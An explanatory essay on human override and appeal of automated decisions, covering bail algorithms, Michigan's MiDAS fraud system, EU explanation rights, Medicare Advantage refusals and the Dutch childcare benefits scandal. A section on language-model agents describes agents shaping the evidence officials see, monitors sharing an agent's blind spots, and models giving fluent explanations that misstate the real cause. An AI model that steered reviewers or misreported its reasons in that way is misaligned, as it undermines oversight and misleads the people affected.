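The most informative study of real overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being rearrested before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges rejected 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

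Judging those overrides is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge may also detain more people only because she is more cautious than the algorithm's designers. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 83% with the lowest risk scores. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges helped the researchers estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

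On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, without increasing the number of people released, which the comparison held constant. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% beat the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

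An agency that wants to let only its best reviewers override may struggle to identify them. Even with tens of thousands of cases, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. An agency with fewer cases would have even more trouble, unless it could check decisions against a known right answer, as it could with payslips.

These judges also had little chance to learn anything new. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant a question. The study is therefore better evidence against overrides based only on a written report than against overrides made after an official has gathered new information, for example by phoning an employer.

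*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that call screeners using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool were less likely to follow it when a technical fault caused it to display an incorrect risk score, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners also had information from the call itself, which may have shown them that a score made no sense.

Broader evidence suggests that such successes depend on people knowing something useful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

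### What accuracy leaves out

Counting correct decisions treats all errors as equally bad. If a wrong refusal leaves a family without food and a wrong payment costs the state a few hundred pounds, the power to override refusals may be worth having even if officials often use it to grant claims by mistake. Suppose a wrong refusal does four times as much harm as a wrong payment, and officials overturn 100 refusals, 40 of them correctly (p = 0.4). If each wrong payment counts as one unit of harm, the overrides prevent 160 units and cause 60. They reduce harm by 100 units, even though they result in 20 fewer correct decisions. With these weights, overrides break even at p = 0.2.

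Someone has to choose the weights, though, and an agency can state them openly. If wrong refusals really are four times as bad, the agency could also build that into the rule, so that claimants wouldn't have to depend on a sympathetic official.

People may also value being heard, whatever the result. A claimant who explains her situation to someone who listens may find a refusal easier to accept, and she learns what evidence would change it. This requires a listener who can act on what she says. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as requiring both the competence and the authority to change the output. The bail judges had both, but they had usually decided before the hearing, so defendants got little of this benefit.

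### Whether human oversight excuses bad systems

Drawing on some of these findings, Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, from privacy laws to manuals for risk scores. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that people be able to override the machine's decisions, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

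Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. The policies also do harm by making faulty software seem safe to adopt. An agency can praise the software for being more objective than its staff, then point to its staff when someone complains. Austria's employment service did something like this with an algorithm for sorting jobseekers, which it promoted as precise but also called a mere "second opinion". When something goes wrong, front-line officials can end up taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

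In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the score. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that changes none is useless. He also thinks that if the court wouldn't trust the score alone, it had little evidence for trusting it with a judge's oversight.

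Green would require an agency to justify in writing both its use of an algorithm and any human oversight of it, with evidence that the oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the system without democratic approval. If software is acceptable only because people will override it often, Green wants the agency to improve it or stop using it.

One reply is that Green's evidence comes largely from predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where the reviewer may know little that the algorithm doesn't. An official who can see that a wage record covers only two months is in a much better position. Green also acknowledges that the Allegheny screeners are a counterexample. His approval process could become another of the procedures that Pahlka complains about.

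Removing the override also wouldn't bring about the institutional scrutiny that Green wants. Australia, for example, removed it from aged care without first testing the finished formula against assessors' judgement. Green doesn't want governments to rely on software alone, so he and defenders of the override disagree less than they seem to.

An agency can apply his argument by asking why it wouldn't run the software without an override. If the reason is that the software makes too many mistakes, an official with fifteen minutes per file is unlikely to make it safe. If the software is good but cases occasionally involve facts that no designer expected, an override is a sensible way to handle them.

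### Agents that act in many steps

Giving a person the power to override assumes that they can step in after the software has reached a result but before it has acted. A language-model agent working on a benefit claim may query the wage database, email the claimant's employer, decide which reply matters, draft a refusal and stop a payment. By the time an official sees the proposed refusal, the email has already had an effect that nobody can take back, and the agent has chosen most of the evidence the official will see.

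Errors can build up over a series of steps. If an agent takes 20 steps and each is independently 99% likely to be right, about 18% of cases will contain at least one error. Some errors won't matter, and the agent may catch others. But an early mistake, such as opening the record of someone with the same name, can produce a file that looks consistent from that point on.

Asking an official to approve every step wouldn't solve this. A thousand claims with 20 steps each would need 20,000 approvals, which would take more than 330 hours at a minute each, and the official would see only fragments of each claim. Reviewing every finished file for 15 minutes would take 250 hours.

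Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that people have to move from checking individual outputs to monitoring agents as they work and intervening when necessary. They also warn that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents do administrative tasks, and that it is hard to predict which tasks they will fail at. So if an agent handles ordinary claims well, an agency can't safely assume it will cope with unusual ones.

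Much of the control over an agent comes before it starts, when someone decides which databases it may read, whom it may contact and how much it may pay. The agency can require approval for steps that are hard to undo, such as cutting off a payment, and let the agent look up records without approval. Software can monitor the other steps and alert an official to anything odd, though a monitor built on the same model may miss the same problems as the agent. The official who approves a step needs the original records, because the agent's summary may leave out a fact that would have changed her mind.

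### Signs of an override that exists only on paper

European regulators say that an organisation can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", but *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that nobody has fully defined meaningful involvement. Reviewers' daily work is better evidence of it than their job descriptions.

The time a reviewer spends on each case is usually easy to get from the system's logs. The 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna would not be enough to open a medical record. A few seconds can be enough for a simple check, such as whether a photograph shows a person driving, but deciding whether that person is breaking the law takes longer.

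A very low rate of disagreement is hard to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed it in 95% of cases. Officers might approve whatever they see, or the system might usually be right. Planting errors among the results can help show which. If reviewers reject 1% of ordinary results but catch nine out of ten planted errors, the low rate probably reflects good software, whereas if they catch only one in ten, they aren't checking the results properly.

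Quotas are a bad sign because they partly determine the outcome before anyone reviews a case. UnitedHealth reportedly set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the software's forecast, and EDPS says that Robodebt staff had targets that rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. A quota for overrides would be no better. Suppose software gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong and a manager demands 100 overrides. Even if reviewers correct all 20 errors, they have to reverse 80 correct decisions to meet the quota, which leaves 80 errors instead of 20.

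Reviewers also need to see the evidence. A reviewer who sees only a score and a recommended result can't discover that a wage record covers two months. An auditor can check whether reviewers have access to the evidence by picking a few recent refusals and asking a reviewer to open the payslips.

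## Building an appeal that works

Unlike an override, which depends on someone inside the institution noticing a wrong result, an appeal starts with the person the result harmed. She often knows something the file doesn't show, such as why two paydays fell in one month. But she has to find out that the institution has made a decision, learn the reason for it, get by while she waits, and reach someone who can replace it with a better one. Even if she succeeds, the next claimant with an early payday has to start from the beginning unless the institution looks for similar cases.

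Michigan's unemployment agency failed at each of these steps between 2013 and 2015, when its software wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

### How Michigan's software found fraud

The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The recession had left Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency deep in debt to the federal government, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). State auditors had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

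Claimants reported their earnings weekly, but some employers reported wages quarterly. MiDAS divided the quarter's wages evenly among its weeks, much as Robodebt spread income across fortnights. A claimant who lost his job partway through a quarter and truthfully reported no earnings afterwards could therefore appear to have hidden income.

The software then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to his online account and gave him ten days to answer. One yes-or-no question was whether he had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, explains in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that certain answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply. The software therefore treated a failure to reply as evidence that someone had meant to deceive the state.

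People accused of fraud had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest. Claimants alleged that penalties regularly ranged from $10,000 to $50,000, according to the summary of their complaint in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan).

### Learning that there is a decision

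Teddy Broe collected unemployment benefits in 2013. In July 2014 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency decided that he had been ineligible, and it sent its messages to an online account he no longer used. He didn't respond, and the debt grew to more than $8,000. He found out and wrote to explain in April 2015, but the agency took his tax refunds anyway and at first rejected his appeal as late. It ruled in his favour that November, almost 16 months after the original decision, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

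Many others were probably in Broe's position. The complaint alleges that MiDAS searched claims going back six years, and someone who has been working for years has little reason to log in to an unemployment account. People had 30 days to appeal, but some allegedly learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund.

But the evidence didn't support everything in the complaint. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained in the federal case, and the Sixth Circuit found that the agency had sent each of them a questionnaire and two notices explaining how to appeal. None of the four lost benefits they were still receiving, and the agency took nothing from them until months or years later. The court held that two supervisors were immune from the claims because no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. It didn't decide whether the forms were constitutional,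 and whether the notices had reached people was no longer at issue.

A notice can therefore be good enough in court and still go unread. An agency can easily check how many recipients have opened their messages, and if half of them haven't, it shouldn't draw conclusions from their silence. Sending a letter as well as an electronic message costs little compared with a wrongful debt. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to use post as well as email when it settled another federal case, as described in its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). For people who still miss the notice, the time limit should start when they actually learn of the decision.

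### Getting reasons that she can contest

The MiDAS questionnaire asked people about fraud without telling them why the software had flagged them. A woman who is told only that the agency thinks she lied can deny it, but she won't know to point out that she earned nothing in the weeks she claimed for unless she is also told that the software averaged her wages. State auditors told the agency in 2016 to give people better information about why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

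EU law now sets out fairly precisely what a useful explanation contains. In the leading case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed showed that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

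An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm owed CK a better explanation, but the city authority in charge of enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had already done enough. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and a list of scores the same rule had produced over a year, so that she could check the answer.

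The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, because they can't contest a decision if they don't understand what led to it. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

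A firm can't withhold information from a customer just by claiming a trade secret. It may have to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure for cases where trade secrets are an obstacle to disclosure.

A good letter to the woman with two paydays would list both payment dates and amounts, and explain that the agency had counted both as one month's income and that she would have qualified if one belonged to another month. She would know at once what was wrong and which payslip to send. The word "actually" in the ruling matters for language models because they can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't match the real cause, which could send her looking for the wrong document.

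This kind of explanation is harder to write for a score that combines hundreds of facts, none of which would have changed the result by itself. The explanation also doesn't let her check that the firm is telling the truth, which worried CK's expert. An outside body with access to the system has to make that check.

### Keeping her money meanwhile

Grant Bauserman followed the appeal procedure and still lost money. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested through its website before the deadline. The protest went to the state's hearing office, which sent it back to the agency, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", and then returned the money.

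A refund doesn't undo all the harm people suffer before it arrives. According to Carr, some of those wrongly accused lost their homes or had their cars repossessed, and many went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years later. Under the 2017 settlement, the agency had to keep delaying collection while someone's appeal was pending.

Stopping a payment that someone lives on can do more damage than demanding an old debt. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must hold a hearing before it ends a person's welfare payments. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion essay, argues that after every automated refusal, benefits should continue until the appeal is heard. It cites the case of Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana who won her appeal the day after she died. An automated system had cut her off for missing an appointment while she was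 in hospital.

Continuing to pay people during an appeal does cost money. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against losing $300 a week and each appeal takes ten weeks. The agency pays out $3 million in the meantime, and if 600 of them lose, $1.8 million goes to people who weren't entitled to it. The agency might recover only part of that, but it could halve the cost by deciding the appeals in five weeks. If it stops the payments during appeals instead, it keeps the money longer when it decides more slowly.

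A first-time applicant has no payment to keep during an appeal, so an agency would have to offer her a provisional one or hear her appeal sooner. Some access can't safely continue during an appeal, such as when a platform suspects an account holder of child abuse. In those cases, a fast decision is the only real protection.

### Reaching someone who can replace the decision

The Michigan complaint alleges that well over 90% of phone calls about appeals went unanswered. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the queue for hearings passed 26,000 cases in April 2015, although it had started growing before MiDAS launched. One advocate complained that people took time off work and travelled to hearings, only to have their cases dismissed when they arrived.

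A person who reviews an automated decision needs the authority to replace it and to consider evidence that the software didn't have. Otherwise the review may only repeat the original calculation, as it probably does in Australia's aged care system when the recorded answers are accurate.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the handling of those complaints, and platforms may not decide them by automated means alone.

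Very large platforms now publish complaint figures in a common format. Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals*, a blog analysis of the reports for the second half of 2025, counts 45.3 million decided complaints on the platforms that disclosed outcomes. Those platforms reversed their original decision at least in part in 17.7 million cases, or 39.1%. The figures are self-reported and come mostly from TikTok, Meta and Google. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

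A reversal rate of 39% could mean that the original decisions were careless, or that the platforms remove material quickly and consider complaints properly afterwards. The second approach may be reasonable for a post but less so for a business's account. The rate also doesn't show how much a person contributed to each review. At one minute each, 45.3 million complaints would take about 755,000 hours, or the work of roughly 850 full-time reviewers for half a year. Companies of this size could afford that, but a minute isn't long enough to consider a complicated explanation.

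"Not solely automated" can also mean very little human involvement. A platform might let software propose an answer to every complaint and have an employee approve the answers in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did with refusals. A member of the European Parliament asked in January 2026 how the European Commission enforces the ban (European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026)). The Commission had already reached the preliminary view in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users add explanations or evidence when they appealed. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue (RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026)).

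### Correcting the cases that nobody appealed

Michigan stopped letting software make fraud findings by itself in August 2015, but left most of the old findings in place. In late 2016 a review of 22,427 of them found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). This is the source of the often-quoted 93% error rate. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, called the rate outrageous and demanded a review of all the automated findings.

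The agency finished a fuller review in August 2017, reported in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70%, were wrong. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases.

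Most of these people had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended fraud. MiDAS was therefore often right about the overpayment but wrong about the fraud accusation, which multiplied the debt by five. In other cases the averaging had created the overpayment. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review of the cases that had also gone to staff, attributed 72% of the reversals so far to averaging.

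The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Compensation for the harm took much longer, because the courts first had to decide whether people could claim it.

| Date | Bauserman's case |
|---|---|
| September 2015 | He sues the agency |
| July 2017 | An appeal court rules that he sued too late |
| 2019 | Michigan's Supreme Court reverses that ruling |
| July 2022 | The same court rules, by four votes to three, that the claimants can seek damages |
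| October 2022 | The state agrees to pay $20 million |
| January 2024 | A judge gives final approval |

In 2019 the court held that the six-month limit ran from when the agency first took someone's property, not from its first letter. The ruling saved Bauserman's and Broe's claims but ended Karl Williams's. It probably also explains why only about 3,200 of the more than 40,000 people affected by the accusations shared the settlement. They received an average of about $6,250 each, before any lawyers' fees were deducted.

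Two of the three dissenting judges in 2022 thought only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes allows courts to award damages, but thought these claims failed it. The majority replied that a constitutional right means little without a remedy, and that the ordinary appeal process offered no adequate remedy for the seizure of property without a fair hearing.

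An agency can look for faults in its rules without waiting for a congressman or a lawsuit. Whenever someone wins an appeal, the agency can record whether the cause was a mistake in that person's file or a fault in the rule. If the rule was at fault, software can search for everyone else the rule affected, which would be much harder with paper files. Robodebt's managers could have done this after the first tribunal rulings against averaging, but they treated each ruling as if it mattered only to the person who had appealed.

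### What a low appeal rate hides

A low appeal rate is weak evidence that most decisions are right, though managers often cite it. Medicare Advantage, the private health insurance that many older Americans choose over the government's own Medicare scheme, shows why. Nearly everyone enrolled needs the insurer's advance approval for some kinds of care.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research group KFF, found that insurers refused 4.1 million requests fully or partly. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. So out of every 1,000 refusals, insurers fully or partly reversed about 93, and 885 went unchallenged.

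Nobody knows how many of the 885 were wrong, and that number matters a great deal. The figures below assume that all 93 reversals were correct.

| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Errors left standing per 1,000 refusals | Share of all errors that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 68% |
| 20% | 177 | 34% |
| 50% | 443 | 17% |
| 80.7% | 714 | 12% |

Even at 20%, appeals would leave almost twice as many errors uncorrected as they fixed. That would be about 726,000 wrong refusals out of 4.1 million.

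The last row is probably too pessimistic, because doctors are more likely to appeal when they think they'll win. KFF adds that some of the original requests may simply have lacked paperwork, so the insurer could have been right both to refuse them and to approve them later. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal. The figures also don't show which refusals involved an algorithm or what treatment the patient wanted, so they don't measure how accurate insurers' software is.

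The newest figures look better for the insurers but aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that six large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the non-urgent refusals that people appealed in 2025. It averaged percentages from the insurers' websites, weighted by enrolment. Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so the appeal rate for 2025 is unknown. They typically answered a request within about a day, but that figure doesn't measure how long a patient waited for a refusal to be corrected.

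Michigan's review showed how often unappealed decisions were wrong, which is not known for Medicare Advantage. Appeals had resolved about 7% of Michigan's fraud cases, and most of the unappealed findings turned out to be wrong. MiDAS was an exceptionally bad system, so an insurer's error rate is presumably much lower, but the insurer could measure it by having experienced doctors re-examine a random sample of its unappealed refusals. If 20% of a sample of 400 were wrong, the insurer would know the true rate to within about four percentage points. It could repeat this every few months for less than the cost of a lawsuit.

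### When complaints become cheap to write

Until recently, the effort of writing an appeal kept many people from making one. A language model can now turn a refusal letter and a few facts into a respectable appeal within a minute. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) reports that these models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

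Some of that extra work is useful. If 20% of unappealed refusals are wrong, many people who should have appealed haven't, and a tool that helps them write appeals will expose some of those errors. It could help most where the old process favoured people who wrote well. But such tools also make it easy to send a weak appeal, or to pad a strong one with ten pages of irrelevant law that someone has to read.

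Even a modest rise in appeals can create a large backlog. An office that receives 100 appeals a week and can decide 110 has no lasting backlog. If appeals rise by 30% with the same staff, the backlog grows by 20 a week and passes 1,000 within a year. People with good cases then wait alongside everyone else, and the institution may be tempted to charge a fee or shorten the deadline for appealing. Both would deter people with little money or time more than people with weak cases.

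An office would do better to start by reducing errors in the original decisions. Michigan's queue of 26,000 built up before any of these tools existed, and a fraud rule that was wrong most of the time must have made it longer. An office can also group appeals that raise the same point. If five hundred letters are about early paydays, staff can settle the question about the rule once and then only have to check the dates. A short form with spaces for the disputed fact and the evidence would make long letters unnecessary, as long as people can still explain problems the form doesn't cover.

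### Whether the reviewer has to be a person

Software could also read the appeals. That might be the only way to answer them all quickly, but some people would then have to appeal one automated system's mistake to another automated system.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers several justifications for a general right to have a human decide, including accuracy, the chance to take part and hear reasons, and individual treatment. He finds that none of them supports such a general right. Human officials can also be inaccurate and hard to understand. He would usually prefer an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which roughly means that people could insist on software whose predictions match what happens.

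Evidence from Michigan gives him some support. Investigators had looked at 22,589 of the fraud findings, and the agency still reversed 44% of them. The reversal rate for findings made by software alone was higher, at 85%, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. A right to a human decision would have given the people judged by software alone an investigator whose fraud findings were wrong nearly half the time.

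But a right to accurate software is hard for one person to use. Broe had a letter about his own case and could not have known that the system was wrong about most of the others. People had to reread thousands of files to find the error rate. Enforcing Huq's right would therefore depend on a regulator or court that could obtain such data, which took years in Michigan.

Other scholars defend human judgement for reasons that would still apply if the software improved. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy the people who judge others should be liable to judgement themselves, which a machine can't be. This argument is serious for criminal punishment but fairly weak for a refund. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), focus on giving people a proper way to challenge an automated decision. That seems closer to what the woman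 with two paydays needs, since she mostly wants someone to look at her payslip.

A workable compromise is to let software grant appeals but not reject them. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and 400 of the original decisions were wrong. If software correctly reverses 250 of them on the first day, the other 750 appeals go to staff, who can spend a third longer on each than if they had to handle all 1,000. If the software could also reject appeals, it might reject the other 150 people with good cases, and if half of them gave up, 75 errors would never be corrected.

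Cases that the automated system doesn't grant should go to a person automatically. Medicare Advantage has a similar rule at a later stage: if the insurer upholds a refusal, it goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. Federal inspectors cited by KFF suggest that this may make insurers review refusals more carefully the first time. In two other markets without this automatic check, insurers overturned only 47% and 43% of the refusals that people appealed. Those markets differ in other ways, so the rule may not fully explain the difference.

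An agency that lets software grant appeals would need to limit this to appeals based on facts the software can verify, for example by checking a payslip with the employer. A persuasive letter shouldn't be enough, now that anyone can produce one in a minute.

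## Changing the system or taking the decision back

An institution that finds a fault in its software must be able to change the software or go back to deciding cases itself. Either may legally require only a signature, but after ten years of relying on the software, an agency may no longer have the people, documents or money to do without it.

A shortage of staff is often the main obstacle to taking decisions back. Suppose a benefits office once had 200 officials who each decided 50 claims a week. Software now decides all 10,000, and the office has kept only 20 officials. If it switches the software off, they can decide 1,000 claims a week, and the backlog grows by 9,000 every week. The office can hire more officials, but they need training. In *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) describe an appeals office at the US Social Security Administration that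 cut the time trainees took to become fully productive from 18 months to five. Even if training took only five months, the benefits office would have nearly 200,000 undecided claims before its recruits were ready, so its manager would tolerate many wrong refusals before switching the software off.

Switching off only part of the system may be possible. If the software refuses one claim in ten, the 20 officials could decide those 1,000 claims themselves while the software kept granting the rest. This doesn't help if the software's mistakes are in the claims it grants.

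Changing the rule can be hard too. The instruction that counts two paydays as one month's income may appear in both the payment program and the debt-collection software, which different teams may have written years apart. If programmers correct only the payment program, a claimant could receive her money and then a demand to return it. Other public bodies may have copied the wrong figure, as happened with the misregistered Dutch car, so the office also needs a record of where it sent the data.

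Budgets add pressure to keep an automated system as it is. Once a finance ministry has counted the savings from a strict rule, relaxing the rule looks like new spending. The Contrarian describes WISeR, a Medicare programme that began using AI in January 2026 to screen certain treatments in six states. WISeR pays its contractors out of the savings from refusals, so a more generous rule would cost them money. Dutch tax officials had a similar incentive when they looked for fraud in childcare benefits.

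### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and works out the exact amount later. The poorest families can get 96% of the cost and the richest about a third. Parents must pay the rest and be able to prove they did.

If a parent couldn't prove part of her share, the tax administration could demand the whole year's benefit back. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by a European panel of constitutional experts, calls this the "all or nothing approach". Suppose childcare cost €10,000 and a parent had no proof of the last €300 she paid. One of the poorest families would then owe €9,600 and one of the richest about €3,300, where a proportionate rule would have asked either for no more than €300. (The childcare bill is invented, but the percentages are real.)

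People often describe the scandal as the work of an algorithm, but the law, the software and the officials each did different damage.

Advisers at the Council of State had warned against passing the 2005 law without a hardship clause, which would let officials make exceptions. The body representing the courts worried that such a clause would bring too many appeals. Parliament adopted one too narrow to help. Under the law, a parent owed the entire amount of any recovery, but the law didn't specify how to calculate that amount. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax administration appealed, and the highest administrative court sided with it for years. In October 2019 that court changed its interpretation although the law's wording had not changed, so officials could presumably have applied the law more leniently all along.

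Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that in 2013 the tax administration adopted a model, trained on past applications, to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. The model used non-Dutch nationality as one of its factors. A high score immediately suspended the family's payments, and an official then investigated. The model therefore made some harmful decisions by itself, but it didn't determine how much families owed.

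Officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error, and often wouldn't say which document was missing. If a parent with that label had to repay more than €3,000, officials also recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, which barred the parent from paying in instalments. Between 2012 and 2019 some 25,000 to 35,000 people received this second label, and in 94% of cases it was unjustified. A special anti-fraud team assumed that 80% of the people it was looking at were "bad". In one investigation, it stopped payments to whole groups of parents and eventually found no fraud.

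That investigation began with a childminding agency, so scrapping the model might not have protected those families. Under a proportionate rule, unfairly selected parents would still have been investigated, but many would have owed hundreds of euros instead of thousands. The strict rule seems to have done the most financial damage, while the model helped determine who suffered it. The Venice Commission did not try to establish how much each cause contributed, and Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

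Amnesty International also found that the tax administration had to recover enough money to pay for its new detection methods. An official who relaxed the rule would have made the operation look like a failure.

### Warnings and repairs

In August 2017 the Dutch ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. The tax administration waited for the families to apply for it. The same year its chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote an internal memo about serious problems in the system. Her colleagues failed to file it, and parliament received the full text only in December 2020.

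The court changed its interpretation 26 months after the ombudsman's report. Parliament passed a proper hardship clause in mid-2020, 15 years after the Council of State's warning, and the government resigned in January 2021.

Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that about 70,000 people have applied and that the government has recognised 44,000 of them as victims. Each victim gets at least €30,000. The government had spent about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025 and expects to need up to €11.6 billion in total, according to its written answers in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The higher figure works out to over €260,000 per recognised parent. The average parent had received about €40,400 after the main assessment, but the total also covers costs such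 as debt relief and claims for further losses.

The repair has been slow even though people examine the cases. A quick first check wrongly turned away 14,805 parents, about a third of everyone the government later recognised. Courts have ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide by a fixed date, and it missed the date in 14,083 cases. At the end of 2025 it still had 8,703 objections to deal with.

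The government aims to finish by the end of 2027. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling many of the claims for further losses completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675. More claims may follow. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

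A flat payment avoids assessing every loss, but it may give some parents more than they lost. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Palmen responded to press reports of possible overcompensation. Some inaccuracy is probably worth accepting, since many of these parents have waited most of a decade. It would have been far cheaper to change the rule in 2017, before more families fell into debt.

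### Changing a rule everywhere at once

A coded rule can be changed quickly, since one correction can reach every office overnight. The same speed lets an agency tighten a rule without anyone outside noticing.

Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that the SSA already makes policy this way. Officials who make the first decision on a disability claim must use a program called eCAT. It takes them through five legal steps on a series of screens and then generates the official explanation of the decision. They keep final authority, but the screens determine which options they see and when. If the program leaves out a line of reasoning that the law allows, that reasoning won't appear in the explanation, and a judge reading the file could think the official had considered and rejected it.

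Talbert's main example is an update that stopped officials from inadvertently relying on one of the agency's rules about claimants' ability to work. The agency changed the software but not the published regulation. But if the reliance was inadvertent, the update may have prevented a mistake, and Talbert doesn't identify anyone who lost benefits because of it. Claimants can also get a fresh hearing before a judge and submit new evidence. His comparison with the US immigration tool that stopped recommending release is stronger, because that change removed an outcome altogether. One study he cites estimated that the change halved releases.

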